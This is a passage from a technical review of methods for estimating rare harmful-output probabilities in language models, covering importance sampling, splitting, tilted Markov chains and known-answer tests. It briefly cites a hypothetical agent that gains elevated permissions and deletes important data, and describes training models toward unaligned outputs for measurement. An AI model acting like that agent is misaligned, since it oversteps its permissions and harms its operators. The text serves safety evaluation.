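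A high hit rate doesn't guarantee a precise estimate either. Liu and colleagues also used the method to estimate the probability that a small story-writing model would produce a toxic continuation. The reference value was 1.2 in 100,000, and 45% of the proposal's stories were toxic. But the estimates from 40 runs had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, somewhat higher than the 2.9 in 100,000 expected from plain sampling with the same number of stories. In the variance formula, r was high but D must have been enormous.

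The same paper identifies a problem with reusing samples after the definition of harm changes. The ideal proposal for the old definition never produces the answers that a broader definition adds, so it fails the support condition for the new event. A practical proposal may produce them, but too rarely. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the true probability for one prompt rose from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000, but the old samples gave an estimate of only 12 in 100,000. An evaluator who switches to a stricter judge should therefore choose a new proposal and sample again.

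### Learning a proposal by training

Angell and colleagues' method needs some harmful answers to start with, both to build the altered versions and to choose among them. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, finding those answers is itself a rare-event problem. In 2026, Yang and colleagues at Columbia University introduced Iterative Unalignment, which trains the proposal without any examples of the event. It makes the proposal by copying the target and adjusting the copy's parameters step by step, which allows much more flexible changes than choosing from a small family of altered versions.

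The training uses a surrogate and a regulariser, which correspond to the two parts of the variance formula. The surrogate is a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, so it can guide training before the event has ever occurred. For example, if the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate can be the average log-probability of that word at each position. The regulariser penalises the proposal for departing from the target's next-token probabilities, which discourages it from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event.

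If the penalty is too weak, the proposal collapses onto a few kinds of output and the estimates come out far too low, but if it is too strong, the event stays rare under the proposal. The method adjusts the penalty during training using the effective sample size, a number computed from the spread of the importance weights.

The surrogate doesn't have to define the event exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate that favours every deletion command would also favour failed attempts, but these only waste samples, because they count as zero in the final estimate. Missing some of the ways the event can happen is more serious, because the proposal may then sample them too rarely. After training, the evaluator draws fresh samples and applies the ordinary estimator, so a poor surrogate leaves the estimate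 unbiased but can greatly increase its variance.

### What the 800-fold gain means

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They chose events whose probabilities they could estimate separately, mostly the appearance of a particular token. Their usual standard of accuracy is that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The table shows results by this standard for ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small.

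| Event | Probability | Plain samples needed | Samples needed after training | Computing, with training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given rare token appears (typical of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times less |
| "the", "was", "connect" appear in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |
| The same three words appear in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
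| "the", "was", "and" appear in that order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more |

The paper's headline result is an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold over plain sampling, including the computing used for training. This result is for single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, at output lengths of 10, 30 and 50 tokens, and the gain stays above 800-fold at every accuracy level plotted. For 50-token outputs at the factor-of-ten standard, the method took about 37 minutes of computing per event, compared with about 25 days for plain sampling. The median gain was 5,670-fold across the wider probability range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, with Gemma-2 included.

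The gains shrink quickly for events that are more common or more complicated. Words that can appear in any order are harder than words in a fixed order, because the proposal has to cover every ordering. Training also takes a fixed amount of compute for each event, so it is worthwhile only when plain sampling would need a very large amount.

None of these events is a harmful answer as a language-model judge would define it. The closest is text that a simple profanity classifier scores above 0.999, which has a probability of about 9 in 100,000 for GPT-2 Small. The method needed 64 samples for this event instead of about 35,000, but it was slower overall, because training alone took 213 seconds and plain sampling would have taken about 160 at the measured speeds. A good surrogate was also easy to write because the classifier adds up a fixed score for each word, which a judge that reads the whole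 answer doesn't do. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with Angell and colleagues' method, which needs examples of the event, so their results don't show which works better on harmful answers.

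## Can the importance weights reveal a bad estimate?

An evaluator can't check an estimate of 5 in a trillion by counting harmful answers, but can examine the importance weights, one for each answer drawn from the proposal. Statisticians have developed several diagnostics that use these weights to judge an estimate. The diagnostics are good at exposing an estimate that depends on a few very large weights, but they can't reveal a kind of harmful answer that the proposal never produced, because answers that weren't drawn have no weights.

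### The average weight

Over all answers, harmless ones included, the weight should average 1, provided the proposal can produce everything the target can:

average of p(y)/q(y) under q = Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y) = 1

This check catches mistakes in the probabilities. For answers of the same length, a consistent gap between two serving engines' log-probabilities multiplies every weight by about the same factor, which changes the average by about that factor too. Diagnostics that depend only on the relative sizes of the weights miss this error. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) notes that one of them, Pareto k-hat, stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a constant.

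An average weight well below 1 can also mean that the run missed answers with large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a coin-tossing example in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. The target is the distribution of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal is the same distribution for a fair coin. About 70% of the target's probability lies above 67 heads, but a run of 1,000 draws from the proposal usually contains no result that high, so the average weight is usually below one half.

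The estimated standard error doesn't reveal the problem in this example. It stays fairly small throughout a run of a million draws because the draws that would enlarge it are missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a general version. If an evaluator stops sampling once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, then with high probability they will stop by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however hard the problem is. The sample size in the proof is extremely large, so the coin example is more relevant in practice.

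The average weight is a weak check for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, missing it completely lowers the expected average by only 0.00001.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of n weighted draws is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size equals the number of draws, n, when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If 99 draws have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about four. No single threshold suits every evaluation, since the effective sample size needed depends on the precision the evaluator wants.

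The formula for effective sample size doesn't depend on what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in an early version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, warn that this can introduce a substantial error. For example, if harmful answers are rare, a plain sample of 500 answers may contain only refusals. Its effective sample size is still a perfect 500, because every weight in a plain sample is 1.

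While training a proposal, Yang and colleagues therefore compute the effective sample size over the whole batch until at least 10% of the outputs are events, and over the events alone after that. With unlimited samples, the events-only effective sample size divided by the number of events equals 1/(1 + D), where D is the chi-squared divergence in their variance formula.

### The tail of the weights

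In the published version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. From S draws, they use the largest 20% of the weights or the largest 3√S, whichever is fewer. The distribution's shape parameter k, whose estimate is called k-hat, describes how slowly weights become rarer as they get larger. When k is 0.5, weights ten times as large are about 100 times as rare, and when k is 1 they are only ten times as rare. The weights have infinite variance if k is 0.5 or more, and an infinite mean if k is 1 or more.

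Vehtari and colleagues consider an estimate from S draws reliable if k-hat is below both 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S). The limit is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for about 2,000 or more. Solving the second condition for S gives a minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1 − k-hat)), which is 100 for a k-hat of 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7 and ten billion for 0.9. Stan's software guide *pareto diagnostics* has an example with 400 draws, where the limit is 0.62. One quantity has a k-hat of 0.64, just over the limit, and the suggested sample size is about 560 draws.

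These limits apply to Pareto-smoothed estimates, which replace the largest weights with values from the fitted curve. Smoothing makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased. The ordinary unbiased estimator needs more draws for the same k.

A language model has a finite number of possible answers up to any given length, so its weights can't have infinite variance. K-hat is still useful, because a limit on the weights makes no difference if no run gets near it. Vehtari and colleagues took 10,000 draws from a proposal whose weights were always bounded, and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had a noticeable weight, and at 1,024 the theoretical maximum weight was about 2 × 10⁷⁷. K-hat rose past 0.7 as the estimates got worse. The weights of long answers can behave similarly, since each is a product of hundreds of token ratios.

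Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a simpler measure, the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights. They average it over repeated runs and accept the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Vehtari and colleagues object that the measure varies a lot between runs, even when the runs are large.

An evaluator estimating query risk should apply all these tail checks to the harmful answers separately. Otherwise the refusals, which often have the largest weights, can hide problems with the harmful answers' weights.

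### An event with two routes

Suppose a model can produce a harmful answer by route A or route B, and the proposal has been trained to use route A.

| Answer | Target probability | Proposal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, route A | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| Harmful, route B | 0.000009 | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| Refusal | 0.99999 | 0.49999 | 2 |

The true query risk is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, and 90% of it comes from route B. The evaluator draws 500 answers from the proposal. The chance that none of them takes route B is (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰, or 99.5%. In those runs about 250 answers take route A, and the estimate is

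250 × 0.000002 / 500 = 0.000001

This is ten times too low, and the textbook 95% interval runs only from about 0.9 to 1.1 in a million.

In the other 0.5% of runs, one answer nearly always takes route B. It adds 0.9/500 = 0.0018 to the estimate, which is then about 180 times too high. The average over all runs is

0.995 × 0.000001 + 0.005 × 0.0018 ≈ 0.00001

The estimator is therefore unbiased, as the theory promises, although no single run comes close to the truth.

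| Diagnostic | Run without route B (99.5%) | Run with one route B answer (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate (truth: 0.00001) | 0.000001 | 0.0018 |
| Average weight | about 1 | about 1 |
| Effective sample size, all answers | about 250 of 500 | about 250 of 500 |
| Effective sample size, harmful answers | 250 of 250 | 1 of 251 |
| Largest weight's share, all answers | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest weight's share, harmful answers | 0.4% | 99.9% |

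In a typical run, every diagnostic looks healthy. The average weight is normally within 0.09 of 1, and the absence of route B changes its expected value by only 0.000009. K-hat detects nothing because the largest weights are all equal. If the refusals' weights were spread evenly between 1.9 and 2.1, k-hat would be negative, which is an excellent score.

The variance formula from Yang and colleagues shows that the problem is weight dispersion within the event. Here r, the harmful share of the proposal's answers, is about 0.5, so the term for event scarcity, (1 − r)/r, is about 1. But D is about 40,500, so the term for weight dispersion, D/r, is about 81,000. As a result, the estimator's true standard error is only 10% smaller than that of plain sampling, even though the proposal gives a harmful answer half the time. A run without route B doesn't reveal this, because its harmful answers all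 have the same weight and the measured dispersion is zero.

### How many samples would have been enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample size needed to estimate a rare event's probability is roughly

n ≈ exp(Σ p\*(y) × log[p\*(y)/q(y)])

where p\* is the ideal proposal, the target restricted to the event. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proposal q is from p\*. In the two-route example, p\* gives route A a probability of 0.1 and route B a probability of 0.9, so

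n ≈ exp(0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.00001)) ≈ 24,500

This is still too few, because 78% of runs of that size would contain no route B answer. The theorem includes a margin for variation in the log-weights within the event, and that variation is very large here.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate rule with an exact condition. The estimate's relative error converges to zero if and only if, for a harmful answer drawn from the target, the ratio of importance weight to query risk becomes negligible compared with n. For route B this ratio is 0.9/0.00001 = 90,000, so n has to be many times larger than 90,000. By the variance formula, a relative error of 10% takes about 8 million samples, while plain sampling needs 10 million.

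Neither result lets an evaluator certify a real estimate, because both require knowing how the target divides its probability among the harmful answers, including those nobody has seen. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this about their own theorem, and they proposed the largest-weight measure for that reason.

### Can this happen in practice?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights observed in training "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". They add that missed paths can make D arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high.

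They illustrate the problem with a toy experiment in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the event and neglects the other. Most batches contained nothing from the neglected side, so the estimates of D were far too low. Estimates of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(q/p\*) over the proposal's own event outputs, clustered near the true value. That makes it a better training penalty, but it doesn't fix the diagnostics, because computing it for a real event requires p\*, and hence the query risk. In the two-route example its true value is 2.3, but an evaluator who used the estimated query risk of 1 in a million would get zero.

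Chatterjee and Diaconis constructed a similar counterexample to their own measure. The proposal is uniform over N outcomes, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. A run of n samples will probably miss that outcome unless n is comparable to N, and all the observed weights will then be equal. An evaluator who knows the exact probabilities could still detect the problem, because the average weight would be about one half instead of 1. This check fails if the missed outcome is rare under the target, because the average weight would then be close to 1 anyway.

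Vehtari and colleagues call such examples artificial and say they have never encountered one in their simulations and applications, except with very few draws. This is reassuring for the smooth statistical models they mostly study, but less so for a proposal trained to produce harmful answers. Training favors whichever route is easiest to amplify, as in the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw when their penalty was too weak.

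### What the diagnostics are good for

When one sample carries a large share of the total weight, that is a sign of trouble. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the largest weight's expected share must become small for importance sampling to converge. In Owen's first attempt at the late-project problem, one simulated project carried 43% of the total weight, so the 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of at most about five. The evaluator can respond by drawing more samples or improving the proposal.

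Discarding the runs that fail would be a mistake. In the two-route example, the only runs that fail are the ones that contain route B, so an evaluator who discarded them would turn an unbiased estimator into one that is always ten times too low.

### Finding the routes that a proposal neglects

Drawing some of the samples from the target caps the weights, but it doesn't make a neglected route much easier to find. If 50 of the 500 draws come from the target, those 50 will include a route B answer only about once in 2,200 runs.

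Angell and colleagues switch from the proposal to the target partway through an answer, which can help much more if the routes begin the same way. Suppose A and B share an opening that the proposal produces half the time, and the target then continues along route B 90% of the time. If sampling switches to the target right after the opening, route B appears in 45% of the draws and every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.00002. Mixing 10% of the target's probabilities into the proposal's at every token also works, giving route B about 4% of the draws and a relative error of about 20% with 500 samples. Neither technique helps if the routes differ from the first token.

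Another safeguard is to use several proposals built in different ways. If a second proposal favored route B as strongly as the first favors route A, it would typically give an estimate of 9 in a million, and the ninefold disagreement would show that at least one proposal is missing something. The higher estimate is more trustworthy, because Markov's inequality bounds the chance of a large overestimate but not of a large underestimate. Drawing half of the 500 samples from each proposal, and computing the weights from the combined distribution, would give the right answer to within about 7%. Agreement between proposals means less if they share a surrogate or a set of starting examples, since both may undersample the same routes.

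Plain sampling gives the most direct evidence when the event is common enough. Angell and colleagues' comparison with 10,000 plain samples per request would expose a proposal that regularly missed the main route on requests with a risk of 1 in 1,000, but it would help little with much rarer harms.

Even one harmful answer sampled from the target is informative, because the evaluator can compute the weight it would have had under the proposal. In the two-route example, a million plain samples would contain about ten harmful answers, nine of them by route B. Each of those nine would have a weight 450,000 times that of the harmful answers in a typical proposal run, which would expose the problem. For a one-in-a-billion event, the evaluator can't expect to find even one such answer and has to rely on known-answer tests, which run the estimator on equally rare events whose probabilities are known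 from another method.

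## What guarantees do splitting and Markov chain methods carry?

Like importance sampling, splitting and Markov chain methods can estimate the probability of an event too rare to measure by counting. Splitting methods sample from the target distribution itself and copy the samples that seem to be heading towards the event. Markov chain methods repeatedly change one output, favouring changes that bring it closer to the event.

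Weighted Ensemble, which splits partial answers, is unbiased with any number of samples. The Markov chain method is only consistent, which means its estimate converges to the true value as the run gets longer but can be biased after any finite run. Splitting on a model's internal activations is neither unbiased nor consistent, because it samples from a fitted approximation to their distribution.

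### Copying partial answers

Weighted Ensemble dates from 1996, when researchers used it to simulate proteins binding to each other. Liu and colleagues, at Tulane University, adapted it to language models in October 2026. The evaluator has the model start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N, and pause at a checkpoint. The evaluator then sorts the partial answers into groups by how likely they seem to become harmful, and chooses how many copies to continue from each group. The evaluator draws these copies at random from the group's partial answers, in proportion to their weights, and splits the group's total weight equally among the copies. The model continues to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

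Suppose six of eight partial answers have begun to refuse and the other two have begun to comply. The evaluator gives each group four places.

| Group | Before | Total weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 6 answers of weight 0.125 | 0.75 | 4 answers of weight 0.1875 |
| Complying | 2 answers of weight 0.125 | 0.25 | 4 answers of weight 0.0625 |

The complying answers now get half of the computing, up from a quarter. Suppose the refusals never turn harmful and the two complying answers do so with probabilities 0.02 and 0.06. Before the draw, the expected final estimate is 0.125 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.06 = 0.01. After the draw, each of the four complying places is equally likely to hold either answer, so it contributes 0.0625 × 0.04 = 0.0025 on average. The four places together contribute 0.01, so the expected estimate is unchanged.

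A bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the evaluator mistakes the 0.06 answer for a refusal, it competes with six refusals for four places and disappears 54% of the time. But each copy that survives has a weight of 0.219 instead of 0.125, so the answer's total weight still averages 0.125 over many repetitions.

The general proof follows the same quantity through the whole run. Each partial answer has a value, which is the probability that it will end up harmful if the model finishes it. The quantity is the sum of weight times value over all the partial answers, and at the start it equals the query risk. As the model writes more tokens, an answer's value can rise or fall, but it stays the same on average because it already averages over everything the model might write next. The random draw also leaves the average of the sum unchanged. At the end every value is 0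 or 1 and the sum is the estimate, so the estimate equals the query risk on average. The evaluator does not need to know the intermediate values.

The proof holds for any grouping based on what the evaluator has seen so far, as long as every occupied group keeps at least one place. Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate is consistent if each group keeps a fixed share of the places as N grows.

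The variance depends on the grouping. Drawing from a group adds variance W²V/n, where W is the group's total weight, n is its number of places and V is the variance of the values inside it, so a good grouping puts together answers with similar prospects. The judge's score is a poor guide to those prospects early on, when an answer may be only a few words long. Liu and colleagues cluster the early partial answers by the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and switch to the judge's score later.

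### What Weighted Ensemble gained in practice

Liu and colleagues compared groupings on the same toxic-story event as for importance sampling (reference probability 1.24 in 100,000). They ran each grouping 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The last row of the table gives the theoretical values for plain sampling with the same budget.

| Grouping | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation of a run | Runs returning zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
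|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Judge's score throughout | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Hidden states, then judge's score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% | 2.16 |
| None (plain sampling) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |

Grouping by the judge's score found toxic stories in nearly every run, but its estimates varied more than plain sampling's. The best grouping halved the number of samples needed. However, Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and switching point to find it, and another hidden-state version in the same comparison gained nothing (1.01). Even with the best grouping, the estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated.

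The averages are only a rough check of unbiasedness. The reference is based on about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is 28%, and the best grouping's average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%. With errors this large, their agreement to within 4% is partly luck.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden-state version was off by 14%, 16% and 26% in the three categories of harmful request. Importance sampling did much worse, but plain sampling would typically have done about as well as the hidden-state version or better. Harmful answers were fairly common in these categories, so splitting could offer little improvement over plain sampling.

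Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. All its text comes from the target, so the old samples remain valid for the new event. In the test with a lowered toxicity threshold, importance sampling gave less than half the true probability, while one hidden-state version of Weighted Ensemble used the old samples and came within 2% of the true value. Weighted Ensemble also never uses the probability of an answer, so numerical differences between serving engines can't distort its weights.

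Copying can only help with partial answers that have already appeared. If every harmful answer begins with a token of probability one in a million, a run with 1,000 partial answers will almost never include one that begins with that token, and grouping them differently won't help. The estimate is still unbiased, but as in the two-route example, that is little help, because almost every run here will return zero. Splitting works best when the model reaches the event through several steps, each only moderately unlikely.

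### A small probability as a product

Adaptive multilevel splitting makes those steps explicit. Suppose every sample has a score and the event is a score of at least 0. With rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0,

P(score ≥ 0) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ 0 | score ≥ L_{K−1})

The evaluator draws 1,000 samples and sets the first level so that 100 of them are above it. The other 900 are replaced with copies of those 100. A Markov chain then alters the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a sample below the level. The evaluator sets the next level from the scores of this new population. If five levels each keep a tenth of the samples, and 300 of the 1,000 samples in the sixth population score at least 0, the estimate is

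0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 0.000003

If the samples at every level were independent, this estimate would have a relative standard error of about 22%. Plain sampling would need about 7 million samples to match that error, compared with 6,000 here plus the computation needed to alter the copies.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, cite a proof that the method is unbiased in an ideal case, where the alterations turn every copy into a fresh draw from the distribution above the current level. In practice, the alterations are limited, so the copies still somewhat resemble their parents. The proof also concerns the probability under the distribution the method samples from, which may differ from the one the evaluator cares about.

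### Splitting a model's activations

That difference matters in Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, published in July 2026. They estimate how often a model that decodes greedily produces a particular rare next token when given random prompts. Only the prompt is random, so the result is not a query risk.

Small random changes are hard to make to text, so GA-AMLS makes them to the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model computes a score for each possible next token. GA-AMLS then scores each sample as the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. When this difference reaches 0, the model outputs the target token.

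Altering activations requires a formula for how probable each set of activations is, and nobody has an exact one. Parulekar and Liu record activations from ordinary prompts, transform them to make the coordinates uncorrelated, and fit a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to each coordinate. They then treat the coordinates as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

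The fit matters most in the tail, where there are few data to check it. For example, if a normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom are scaled to the same mean and variance, the probability of exceeding the mean by five standard deviations is about 3 in 10 million under the normal and 7 in 10,000 under the Student-t, which is more than 2,000 times higher. GA-AMLS estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, so drawing more samples would bring the estimate closer to that probability, but not necessarily to the true one. Parulekar and Liu therefore say that the guarantee holds only "up to prior mismatch". They also warn that some of the activations found this way may not correspond to any text.

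GA-AMLS was tested on models with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts run in an earlier study. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that produced the token, so it returned zero. An older activation method, which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS estimates were centred closer to the reference values, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which activation method ranked first depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates.

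Some GA-AMLS estimates were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal prompts. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the tails of the fitted distribution, and their diagnostics did not point to poor mixing of the chain. The weak point in the guarantee therefore caused errors even in small models with simple prompts. Parulekar and Liu regard the estimates as diagnostic evidence that should be combined with tests on real inputs.

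### Walking through a tilted distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, work with whole texts in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They define a tilted version of the model's distribution:

p_λ(y) = p(y) × e^{−λφ(y)} / Z(λ)

Here φ(y) is a score for the text, λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Negative values of λ favour high scores. At λ = −0.5, the tilt multiplies the probability of a text that scores 14, relative to one that scores 4, by about 150.

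The model can't write text directly from the tilted distribution, so Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain. They cut the current text at a random point and let the model write a new ending. If the score changes from φ to φ′, they accept the new text with probability

min(1, e^{−λ(φ′ − φ)})

At λ = −0.5, the chain always accepts a rise from 6 to 8 and accepts a fall from 6 to 4 with probability 37%. After a rejection, the old text counts as a sample again. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model generated the new ending. If texts can differ in length, the exponential must also be multiplied by the old length divided by the new one.

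Each tilt covers a different range of scores, and a method called MBAR combines the samples from all of them. It treats the samples as draws from one mixture and divides each text's count by the factor by which the mixture changes that text's probability. For example, if a tenth of the samples are untilted and the rest come from a tilt that makes a certain text 1,000 times as probable, the mixture makes it about 900 times as probable, so each occurrence counts as 1/900. MBAR solves for all the unknown Z(λ) values together by requiring every tilted distribution to sum to one.

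The combined estimate is consistent because each chain approaches its tilted distribution as it runs. It is biased when the chains have finite length, since each chain needs time to move away from its starting text and the Z(λ) values are estimates.

### The TinyStories experiment

Dorman and colleagues tried this on an 8-million-parameter story model with 100-token continuations. One of their two scores was a readability index that rises with word and sentence length and roughly tracks the school grade needed to understand a text. For each score, they used ten tilts in each direction. They increased the strength step by step so that each stage started from a text close to the kind it was meant to sample. Each chain ran for 40,000 steps per tilt, and they discarded the first tenth of its samples.

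They also discarded every tilt with a Gelman–Rubin statistic of 1.1 or more. This statistic compares the variation between parallel chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. The rule removes chains that have clearly settled in different regions, but it can keep chains that all miss the same region. It also tends to discard the most information where the method is most needed. Strong tilts reach the rarest texts, but Dorman and colleagues found that chains run at these tilts often became stuck on a single extreme text, such as a story that turns into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times.

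They compared the result with about 4 million plain samples, which took a similar number of generated tokens. The combined chains covered scores with estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than the plain samples could show, and gave much narrower relative intervals in the tails. But doubling the chains' length changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. On one of four other prompts, plain sampling reached further into one tail than the chains did.

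### Why the Columbia group found no hits

Yang and colleagues at Columbia ran the Markov chain method on events with independently estimated probabilities. It produced no hits for events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the chain making local changes to a text, which makes it hard to find isolated groups of texts in which the event occurs.

The two tests used different kinds of event. Readability changes gradually. A slightly longer sentence raises the score a little, the chain tends to keep it, and the next change can build on it. In most of Yang and colleagues' events, a given token either appears or doesn't. The ordinary model generates all the endings, and the tilt only affects which ones the chain keeps. If the score stays flat until a one-in-100-million token appears, the chain will find that token no faster than plain sampling.

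Dorman and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend a smoother substitute score for yes/no events, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. But a substitute works only if following it leads the chain to the event. Yang and colleagues list score-guided Markov chains among the methods that can fail even when an informative search signal is available.

The tests also had different standards of success. Yang and colleagues could compare an estimate with a known probability. Dorman and colleagues' only independent reference was plain sampling, which provides no estimate for the deepest tail. Their experiment shows that the chains can generate texts with extreme scores and assign them plausible probabilities, but those probabilities remain unverified. The Columbia result doesn't show that they are wrong, only that the gain over plain sampling can't be assumed for a yes/no safety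 event. Yang and colleagues were also comparing the chains with their own method, on events chosen to test that method.

### Errors that break the guarantees

Weighted Ensemble is the easiest of these methods to check, because it should be unbiased even in tiny runs. An evaluator can choose a request that the model answers harmfully a few percent of the time, run the method thousands of times with only eight partial answers per run, and compare the average estimate with the fraction of harmful answers in ordinary sampling. The two should agree under any grouping of the partial answers, including a random one.

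Checking only that the weights add up to 1 can miss a serious error. Suppose the code lets every copy keep its parent's weight. In the earlier example, all eight new partial answers would have a weight of 0.125, and the total would still be 1. But the complying group's weight would double to 0.5, which would double the expected estimate. The evaluator should compare each group's total weight before and after the draw.

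A simple check of the Markov chain method is to set the tilt to zero, which should reproduce ordinary sampling. If the code omits the length factor, a 200-token answer will appear twice as often as it should relative to a 100-token answer. The check is a weak test of the accept-reject rule, because with no tilt and a fixed length the chain accepts every change. Code that fails to count the old text again after a rejection would therefore pass. The evaluator can find that error by comparing the chain's samples with the exact tilted distribution, using a toy model with few enough outputs to compute it. Gandy and Scott's unit tests for Markov chain code also apply wherever exact draws are available.

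Dorman and colleagues' printed algorithm contains a different kind of error. The algorithm always keeps at least the first token of the continuation, so a chain can never change that token. This hardly matters for their main prompt, which stops partway through the word "rhinoceros" and makes the next token nearly certain. It could matter a great deal for a safety question, because the first token often determines whether the model refuses. Pooling many untilted chains would hide the error, because their starting tokens come from the model in the right proportions, so the evaluator has to check that the first token changes within a single chain.

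| Method | Error | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Copying the most promising answer in a group instead of drawing at random | Estimate too high (0.015 instead of 0.01 in the example) | Average many tiny runs and compare with a plain count |
| Weighted Ensemble | Repeating runs that return zero | Estimate too high | Fix the number of runs in advance and average all of them |
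| Multilevel splitting | Accepting changes that take a sample below the level | Estimate too low | Recompute every score after the alterations |
| Multilevel splitting | Altering the copies too little | Unstable estimates, because the samples are nearly identical | Double the number of alterations and compare the results |
| GA-AMLS | Fitting a distribution with the wrong tails | An error that more samples don't remove | Compare estimates for more common tokens with direct counts |
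| Tilted Markov chains | Leaving gaps between neighbouring tilts | Unreliable weights when MBAR combines the runs | Measure the overlap (Dorman and colleagues require at least 0.03) |

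## How are rare-event estimators tested against known probabilities?

A known-answer test compares an estimator's result with a probability found by another method. People build these estimators for events too rare to count, whose true probabilities nobody knows, so testers use substitute events. They find the probabilities of these substitutes either by drawing far more samples than the estimator is allowed or by a calculation that works only for that kind of event.

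### A benchmark built by brute force

Wu and Hilton began this line of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They estimated how often a small transformer's most probable next token is a given target token when the prompt is random. The model decodes greedily, so all the randomness is in the prompt. They used eight kinds of prompt, such as hexadecimal strings, English words and Python code, and drew every token independently.

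The researchers tested three models, with one, two and four layers. For each model and each kind of prompt, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and counted the outputs. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 times per target, which is too few for plain sampling to give a useful answer.

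Wu and Hilton compared two families of estimator. Methods in one family, input search, look for prompts that produce the target token and reweight them, as in importance sampling. One version adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately, and the other uses a Markov chain, which can also find combinations of tokens that together produce the target token.

Activation extrapolation can estimate a rare event's probability without finding a prompt that causes the event. It runs ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores, and calculates the event's probability under that distribution. The better of the two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each prompt's final activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts yield 4.3 billion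 synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target.

Both families did better than the best constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling, and input search did best. Of the two input-search methods, searching position by position worked better on the one-layer model, and the Markov chain worked better on the four-layer model. They performed about equally on the two-layer model. The ranking was similar on four kinds of prompt that Wu and Hilton held out until they had finished developing the methods.

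When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, and it still performed worse than input search. They attribute this to the assumption that the two parts are independent. They remain interested in activation extrapolation because finding a suitable input is sometimes hopeless. For example, if a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

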